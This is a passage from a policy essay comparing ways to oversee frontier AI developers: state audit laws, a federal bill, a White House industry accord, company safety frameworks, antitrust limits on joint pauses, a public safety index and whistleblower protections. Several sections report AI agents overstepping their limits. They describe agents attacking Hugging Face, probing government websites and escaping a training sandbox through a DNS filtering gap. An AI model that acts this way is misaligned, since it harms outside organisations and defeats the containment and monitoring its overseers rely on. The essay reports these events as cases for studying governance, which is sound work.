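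The two checks can also disagree in the other direction, as when a company breaks its word by skipping a test on a model that turns out to be harmless. That breach is still worth knowing about, since the next model may be dangerous.

An intermediate option is to review whether the company's plan is adequate. The reviewer would ask whether 50 percent is a sensible threshold and whether the test can detect the danger, but might never run the model.

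Checking whether a company keeps its promises is the easiest of these to put into law, because the company has already written down what it should be doing. A product test requires someone to decide what result is good enough, and nobody has done that for most frontier risks. This may be why legislators have started with promises.

### Four laws and bills

The table compares the three designs with the main American measures.

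| | Compulsory? | What the verifier checks | What the developer gains | Who licenses verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Whether the company meets requirements designed to achieve the government's outcome | A choice of regulator | Government |
| Ball | No | Whether the developer meets the private body's standards | A safe harbor for misuse by customers | A government commission |
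| Fathom | For catastrophic risks only | Whether the AI system meets the government's outcome | Legal clarity, access to insurance and a market advantage | Government |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | Whether the developer complies with the act | No special legal protection | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Mainly internal controls needed to comply with state law | An audit that a court may consider | Government Operations Agency |
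| Connecticut pilot | No | Whether products meet outcomes set by the state | Some help in court and a market signal | Consumer-protection department |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, for very large developers | Whether the developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk | Relief from state audit laws | Federal government |

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The law borrows most of its duties from California's SB 53 and begins to apply in January 2027, but the yearly audits don't start until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to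 frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the audits. An auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and emergency-management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though AI auditing has few of either, and the analysis describes no scheme for licensing auditors.

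Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the law a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the auditor mostly verifies that the company keeps its own promises. As under SB 53, the developer writes its own safety framework, so a company that faithfully carries out a weak plan should pass. Auditors may recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, which is different from recommending a stricter plan.

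Connecticut comes closer to the theory, on a much smaller scale. According to Fathom, the state will set safety outcomes and independent experts will verify whether products meet them. The consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for the multiyear pilot. Their certification will help a company in court without fully shielding it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The article's main objection to IVO schemes is that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Because Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, it will probably show more about how IVOs treat willing companies than reluctant ones.

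The most ambitious bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require "very large" frontier developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed IVOs. According to BillTrack50, the aim is to ensure that the developers' frameworks adequately mitigate catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a company would need $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending to count as very large, and the bill's size tests cover the preceding 36 months.

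Assessing whether the framework is adequate goes further than an Illinois audit, but it isn't clear how far. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Fathom wrote that the draft called for IVOs to use their own tools to examine the models themselves, and compared this to a crash test. The Assembly committee's analysis of the draft describes a compliance check and a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. An IVO could do much of this from documents and interviews. The draft would have given IVOs unredacted records and access to staff, so they could at least learn what tests the company had run.

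Hadfield and Clark envisioned verifiers that could fine developers, but none of the American measures gives verifiers that power. Under the June draft, an IVO that found a serious problem would have notified the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, who could then have asked a court to intervene. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed the IVOs and disciplined those that broke the rules.

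### What survived of SB 813

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after the bill had lost its best-known provision. AI Frontiers incorrectly reported that the bill had failed.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks changes to the bill. In an early version, the state Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models, for renewable three-year terms. To qualify, an organization needed a plan to reduce risks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and models that escape. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators then removed the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs and had a new state commission designate them. By July 2026 the commission was to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one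 for safety well beyond it, but the final law includes neither the commission nor the tiers.

The enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how organizations apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and when to suspend them. Applicants must state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report summarizing its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

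No developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The liability shield has shrunk to one sentence, which makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

The enacted law gives developers much weaker protection than the earlier proposals. Suppose a criminal uses an approved model to empty somebody's bank account and the victim sues the developer. Under Ball's safe harbor, the victim would lose unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Under the early SB 813, the victim could win by proving that the developer was careless. Under the enacted law, the court can consider the audit alongside other evidence, with no presumption in the developer's favor. An audit that found serious faults might help the victim.

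The law also omits the first step of the theory, because it does not require the agency to set a level of safety. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The only kind of audit the law defines is a check of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. An IVO must have expertise in assessing a model's risks, but California has not yet set an outcome for it to verify.

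AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the wider AI auditing trade. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. Auditors must meet independence standards. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency that runs the registry, which can remove offenders and refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because they already answer to the state's accountancy board.

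Both laws are easier to understand as preparation for a later mandate. The Assembly committee's analysis lists four bills, including SB 53, that dropped the independent audit requirements in their earlier versions. It suggests that the obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. Industry groups had made a similar point in a letter opposing AB 1405, calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". California is now building that system, but slowly. Newsom's order of September 18 asked for advice on stationing IVOs inside developers, although the state may not settle who qualifies as an IVO until 2028.

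### The objection that state rules will fragment standards

The software industry's main objection is that California should not build its own system. In August, BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, said the state was acting too early because national and international bodies are still developing AI standards. It wanted California to build on their work instead of creating a separate regime. TechNet, another trade group, warned in its letter against SB 813 that developers could face conflicting best practices in California, Ohio and Connecticut, with no clear gain in safety.

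A developer normally releases the same model in every state. If three states each approved their own verifiers and set their own outcomes, the developer might have to pay for three sets of tests on one model. When the outcomes differ only in strictness, the developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest. Contradictory outcomes are harder to fix, but TechNet gave no example of a contradiction in the passage the committee quoted.

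The enacted SB 813 addresses part of the objection. It drops the California definition of substantially exceeding minimum compliance that TechNet had complained about. Under GovBuddy's text of the law, the agency must also align its criteria with existing auditing standards and accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Both duties apply only "to the extent practicable", so much depends on how the agency applies them. Because no developer has to hire an IVO, the law itself can't force anyone to pay for a duplicate audit.

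Supporters of private verification reply more generally that verifiers can cross borders more easily than agencies. Ball designed his private bodies to operate across state lines, so that states could act without creating a patchwork of rules. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could recognize one another's standards, which would let one verifier's test count in several places. The argument is plausible, but it requires the states to cooperate, and so far they have designed their schemes separately.

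Congress could create a single national system. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose their own auditing obligations on developers, according to BillTrack50. But the national system might not cover the same companies. A frontier developer with revenue of $1 billion a year will need an annual audit under Illinois law. It would probably be too small to need an IVO under the federal bill, and if the bill overrode the Illinois law, it might not need the state audit either.

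## The case for industry standards and company self-governance

Private verifiers and state inspectors both need a standard to check against, and developers have written most of the existing rules for frontier AI. Supporters of self-governance think this is right, arguing that developers know their systems best, can change a practice in days, and will follow rules they helped to write.

The claim that companies understand their own systems better than outside inspectors do is hard to dispute. When an OpenAI agent got past a network filter in September 2026, the people who ran the filter were best placed to understand the gap, and an inspector would have needed their help. The claim that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped write is weaker. Engineers probably do take a safety test more seriously when they chose it themselves, but a company that helps write a rule can also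 write one it already meets.

The Trump administration has adopted much of this argument. On September 29, 2026, the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump told reporters the same day that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody to come and get into them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House AI task force's proposals. Company rules also go out of date, but a company can replace them without a majority in Congress.

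### The White House accord

Also on September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms. Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
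2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are resolved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote that it might make sense to put these steps into law over time, but that they would carry them out even if no one required them to.

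Large banks organize their risk controls in a similar way, with compliance staff, auditors and a board committee checking the people who take the risks. Banks also have government supervisors, but the accord has no equivalent. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding", suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, and promised to name someone to oversee it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he also expects the companies to be "policing each other".

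On paper, the accord's promise of an outside auditor goes further than California's SB 53, which requires none. But California can fine large developers under SB 53, whereas the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Rugaber and colleagues also found that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

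Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the accord as a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions to answer. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's wording supports Wheeler, because the auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate.

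### Safety frameworks, shared practice and formal standards

Private rules for frontier AI come in three main kinds, and how each is made affects how quickly it can change and how much outsiders can influence it.

A company writes its own safety framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the usual pattern: the company assesses the risks of its models, decides in advance what level of risk would be serious, commits to particular precautions at each level, and prepares to pause if the precautions aren't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

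An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This lets OpenAI change the framework quickly, but outsiders have no vote.

Companies develop shared practices by comparing their methods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly for this purpose. One of its reports describes safeguards that members commonly use, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or trying to make a trained model unlearn it, and the known limitations of these safeguards. The report doesn't cover organizational security, risk governance or safety culture, though several of the failures in 2026 involved the security of companies' own test environments. Reports like this can help developers learn from their rivals, but no rule requires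 a developer to do as much as the others.

Formal standards come from bodies with set procedures and wider membership. In the United States, NIST publishes drafts, takes public comments and then issues voluntary guidance, such as its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Experts at the international bodies ISO and IEC write drafts, and national standards organizations vote on them. An ISO standard normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Developing one normally takes about three years. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, work in a broadly similar way, but the European Commission can ask them to write standards that support an EU law.

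The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. An organization that follows it must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, keep records and correct faults. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so two developers could both be certified while accepting very different levels of danger.

The argument from speed therefore supports company frameworks much more than formal standards. A three-year standards project that began when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would have finished in late 2025.

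### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A voluntary standard becomes hard to ignore once lawmakers, insurers and customers rely on it. The American electrical code, for example, is a private text that many states and cities adopt as law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court noted that many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't follow the code, and that testing laboratories normally wouldn't approve products that didn't meet it.

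AI standards are starting to gain force in similar ways. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defense against some claims if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. A contract can make a standard binding without a statute. If a hospital requires its AI supplier to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier that lets the certificate lapse breaches the contract. A court can also use a published standard to judge whether a developer took reasonable care, although the tugboat case shows that following common practice is not always enough.

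SB 53 requires large developers to comply with frameworks they wrote themselves. This gives a company a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. OpenAI now has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's law and the EU Code of Practice. The *Preparedness Framework* still sets out OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

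Keeping them separate makes sense because a company may hesitate to try a new precaution if it could be fined for abandoning it later. But the separation probably makes it harder for California to punish OpenAI for dropping a promise that appears only in the voluntary document. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, which might cover some broken safety promises. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out of his list of agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

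### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on private standards. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards for the act. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but then has to show that the method meets those requirements.

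In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures aimed at finishing the main standards by the end of 2026, about twenty months late.

The act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026. Companies would have had to obey them before the standards existed. The Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus* in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states later agreed to one. The rules now take effect in December 2027 for most high-risk uses. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, they take effect in August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

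These rules mostly concern uses of AI rather than frontier models, whose developers can rely on the Code of Practice in the meantime. They still show a drawback of leaving the details to private committees, because a law passed by elected politicians could not work as planned until the committees reached a consensus. The delay need not have been deliberate, since the subject is new and hundreds of experts were trying to agree on it.

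### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI is a good test of self-governance because it stopped valuable work several times in 2026 when no law required it to. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described two warning signs, its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Axios described this in August as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is much narrower than a halt to all training.

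The September pause followed another escape. OpenAI had given an agent a search task and a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. On September 20 the agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1.

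OpenAI explained the decision by referring to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. The safety case relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Writing assumptions down is useful because if an incident proves one wrong, the company has a clear reason to stop, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tests them beforehand.

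On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal. According to Rugaber and colleagues, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model that day because of safety concerns.

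By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had changed how it trains models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

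OpenAI found a fault, stopped work and redesigned its training in about two months, which is fairly close to what supporters of self-governance promise. SB 53 gave California no power to order any of these steps. But the company's controls had failed repeatedly. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

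Outsiders could check some of what happened, mostly where the agents had interacted with other organizations' computers. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, the Securities and Exchange Commission said that they had accessed no nonpublic information. The AI evaluator Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it.

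The public had no comparable way to check what OpenAI did inside its own network. It could not tell whether every training run had stopped, whether engineers had closed the gap before restarting, or whether the new reviews had ever held a model back. The dates are also unclear. Condon puts the first pause in July, but Heath reported it as news on August 18. The 35-second limit starts only when someone notices a problem and gives the order, so it excludes any delay before then.

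Motives are no easier to verify. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing capacity. Pausing a training run can free chips for paying customers, so it may cost a company less than it appears to. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but an outsider can't rule it out.

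Astra is perhaps the most important case. In August OpenAI thought the model might have Critical capability, and by September 11 it was already on the market. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's management decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It may have decided correctly, but the company stood to profit from the release.

### Promises under competition

One of the two main objections to self-governance is that a company can drop a promise when a rival gets ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework openly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

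In 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready in advance. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead.

Supporters of a state regulator make the same argument about competition. If Anthropic can't keep a safety promise unless its rivals make it too, the rivals have to change their behavior, and Anthropic has no authority over them.

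OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and cites them as evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety first anyway. It also wants developers to adopt the same limits. If every developer followed them, none would fall behind the others by doing so. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposed series of thresholds based on how far AI systems exceed human abilities. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model.

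The plan leaves open where the thresholds would be and what would count as passing. It also needs a way to catch cheating. Suppose five developers agree not to cross a threshold for six months, and one secretly crosses it. That developer gets a six-month lead, and the other four may not find out until it releases the model. Because developers can't inspect each other's training runs, they will have reason to suspect each other even if everyone is keeping the agreement.

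Microsoft, which also builds AI models, does not think voluntary measures are enough. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on the standards and practices already emerging in industry, while keeping authority over the requirements. Developers would still supply much of the technical content, but they would have to follow it.

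### Joint restraint and antitrust law

The other main objection is that developers who agree to hold back may be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a test for bioweapon risks is fairly easy to defend, because each company can still build and sell what it likes. An agreement to delay new models for six months looks much more like a cartel restricting supply.

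A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and left any exception to Congress. AI companies defending a joint pause in development would be making a very similar argument.

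Writing formal standards carries some risk too. In *Allied Tube*, steel conduit makers had packed a meeting on the electrical code with people who would vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that a plastic conduit maker could sue. Large AI developers could abuse a standards body similarly, for example by voting for a security requirement that only they could afford.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown.

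Matching public statements are usually not enough to prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will presumably look for further evidence. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Eleven days after the suit, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one". Neither remark shows that anyone agreed to delay a product, but both help explain why company lawyers might be nervous.

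The accord's regular meetings on safety standards will give competitors more occasions to talk, and Trump's signature offers them less antitrust protection than it might seem to. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from liability for price-fixing just because federal officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it.

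The companies disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about shared tests and incident reports, but Amodei's concern makes more sense for an agreement to slow development.

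Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). An exemption broad enough to allow a joint pause might also let companies hold back products to keep prices high, and it could be hard to tell the two apart. With guidance, developers would know which conversations officials consider lawful, but private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, could still sue. Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring every developer to observe the same limits, since a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with its rivals.

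## The case for scrutiny by civil society, whistleblowers and the press

A safety rule does little good unless somebody notices when a developer breaks it and somebody with power is willing to act. Supporters of civil society oversight think regulators and auditors will often miss violations or fail to act on them. An agency that relies on company reports knows mostly what the companies choose to tell it. An official who learns of a danger may ignore it if voters aren't asking about it. Researchers, campaigners, journalists and whistleblowers can supply information and pressure, and they don't depend on developers as clients. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls for an "independent public interest layer of accountability" between company self-regulation and state enforcement.

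"Civil society" covers people who do quite different jobs. Some find harms, some grade companies, some write bills, some protect insiders, and some sue.

### Finding harms

The evaluator Transluce didn't need OpenAI's permission to discover the apparent attack on the Education Department's website in 2026, because the agents had left traces outside the company. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that much of what the public knows about the recent loss-of-control incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

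Incident databases are a slower way to find harms. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a public archive that relies heavily on news reports. It is useful for showing patterns. A single report of a chatbot encouraging self-harm might be a fluke, but forty similar reports suggest a design fault. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that documented incidents were increasing while developers became less transparent in 2025. A rising count doesn't prove that AI is getting more dangerous, since more people now use it and more journalists cover it. These archives also miss nearly everything that happens inside a laboratory.

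### The AI Safety Index

The most prominent attempt to grade developers in public is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition, its fourth, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators cover both the product, such as scores on safety benchmarks, and the company, such as whether unaffiliated experts can test a model before release or whether crossing a danger threshold triggers a specific response.

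The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores, with an A worth 4.0 and a C worth 2.0.

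| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the 2026 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | 0.5 | No |
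| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | 0.5 | No |

No company scored above a D+ in the "existential safety" domain, which covers how ready a company is to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The broad ranking is probably more reliable than the exact scores. With seven reviewers choosing their own weightings, the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing. A bigger limitation is that the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't assess how much they spend protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A developer that works carefully but publishes nothing will therefore get a bad grade, and one that describes its precautions well may get a better grade than it deserves.

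Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share serious concerns about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute says it chose graders with no conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group now sponsoring bills to regulate some of the companies being graded. In February 2026 the institute launched its own multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. None of these interests is commercial, but readers should know about them.

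Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That might excuse some missing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which a company with open models could do as easily as any other.

### What the grades changed

The change that the Index most plausibly helped to cause is the publication of whistleblowing policies, which tell employees how to report a danger and what protection they will get. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after the press had exposed its restrictive exit agreements. That July the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders, started a campaign asking the other companies to publish theirs. According to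 The Information, one unnamed company replied with a cease-and-desist letter. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) records that Anthropic said in the Index's next survey that it planned to share more of its policy soon. The policy was public by early 2026.

The survey may have helped by getting Anthropic to state its plan in writing. But more than 35 signatories had joined the AI Whistleblower Initiative in asking for the same thing, and the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it is hard to say how much the Index contributed.

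Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also noted that more than half of them now answer it, though there was little interest at first. That is progress, although xAI answered earlier surveys and then stopped.

The institute itself reports that, over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Bad grades seem to lead companies to make cheap improvements but not expensive ones. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs almost nothing, while a pause could cost billions of dollars.

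### Campaign groups as authors of bills

In California, a bill's formal author is the legislator who introduces it, while a "sponsor" is an outside person or group that proposes the bill, often helps draft it, and lobbies for it. The youth-led group Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Newsweek lists state Attorney General Rob Bonta as a third sponsor and reports that all three also sponsor SB 27. It isn't clear who wrote which clauses.

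The two groups also sponsored SB 53, so they follow it more closely than a busy legislator might. After helping to pass the law, they saw that the incidents of 2026 did not clearly trigger its reporting duty, and they proposed a fix on the first day of the next legislative session.

The groups are also in a hurry. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, wrote that AI systems could begin fully improving themselves in 2027, leaving little time "to get these bills right". He invited readers to suggest improvements, which is sensible, but a sponsor who believes time is that short may accept a clause that needed another month of work.

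Elected legislators still have to vote for any law that campaigners write, and trade associations also lobby over the wording of AI bills. Some people will nonetheless dislike unelected campaigners having this role. AB 1 is evidence that campaign groups can get a serious proposal introduced, but not yet that they can get one passed.

### What the law protects when insiders speak

Outsiders can't see most of what happens before a model's release, so scrutiny depends heavily on employees. SB 53's whistleblower protections are so narrow that they are easier to understand from examples than from the statute's text.

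| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect the person? |
| --- | --- |
| A safety tester tells the state Attorney General that a new model could help someone to make a pandemic virus | Yes, if the tester has good reason to think the danger is specific and substantial |
| The same tester tells a newspaper | No |
| A contractor who ran the same test tells the Attorney General | No |
| A salesperson who saw the results tells the Attorney General | No, though California's general whistleblower law may help if the salesperson reasonably believes the company broke a law |
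| The tester tells the Attorney General that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves | Probably not, because harm to one teenager at a time falls outside the act's definition of "catastrophic risk" |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

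For this position, the most important gap in SB 53 is that it does not protect employees who talk to the press. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that many of the biggest technology stories began with insiders, such as Frances Haugen and Sarah Wynn-Williams at Meta. If employees were the sources for the New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns before the Hugging Face attack, SB 53 did not protect them.

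Some companies promise more than the law requires. The institute scored each company's policy on 29 criteria, including whether it protects employees who go to the media when internal and official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Google scored 10 out of 10 on that criterion, OpenAI scored 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored 0, although Anthropic had the best policy overall. Such a promise is weaker than a law because the company that makes it is also the one that might retaliate.

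The European Union's whistleblower directive protects disclosures to the public in similar circumstances. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act, starting in August 2026 according to the Longterm Wiki. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill gaps in federal law.

Contracts can silence people too. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. In 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Wynn-Williams to stop promoting her memoir because she had signed such an agreement. The Index's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although its written policies were reasonable. An employee deciding whether to speak will probably pay more attention to what happened to the last person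 who did than to the company's written policies.

### Suing

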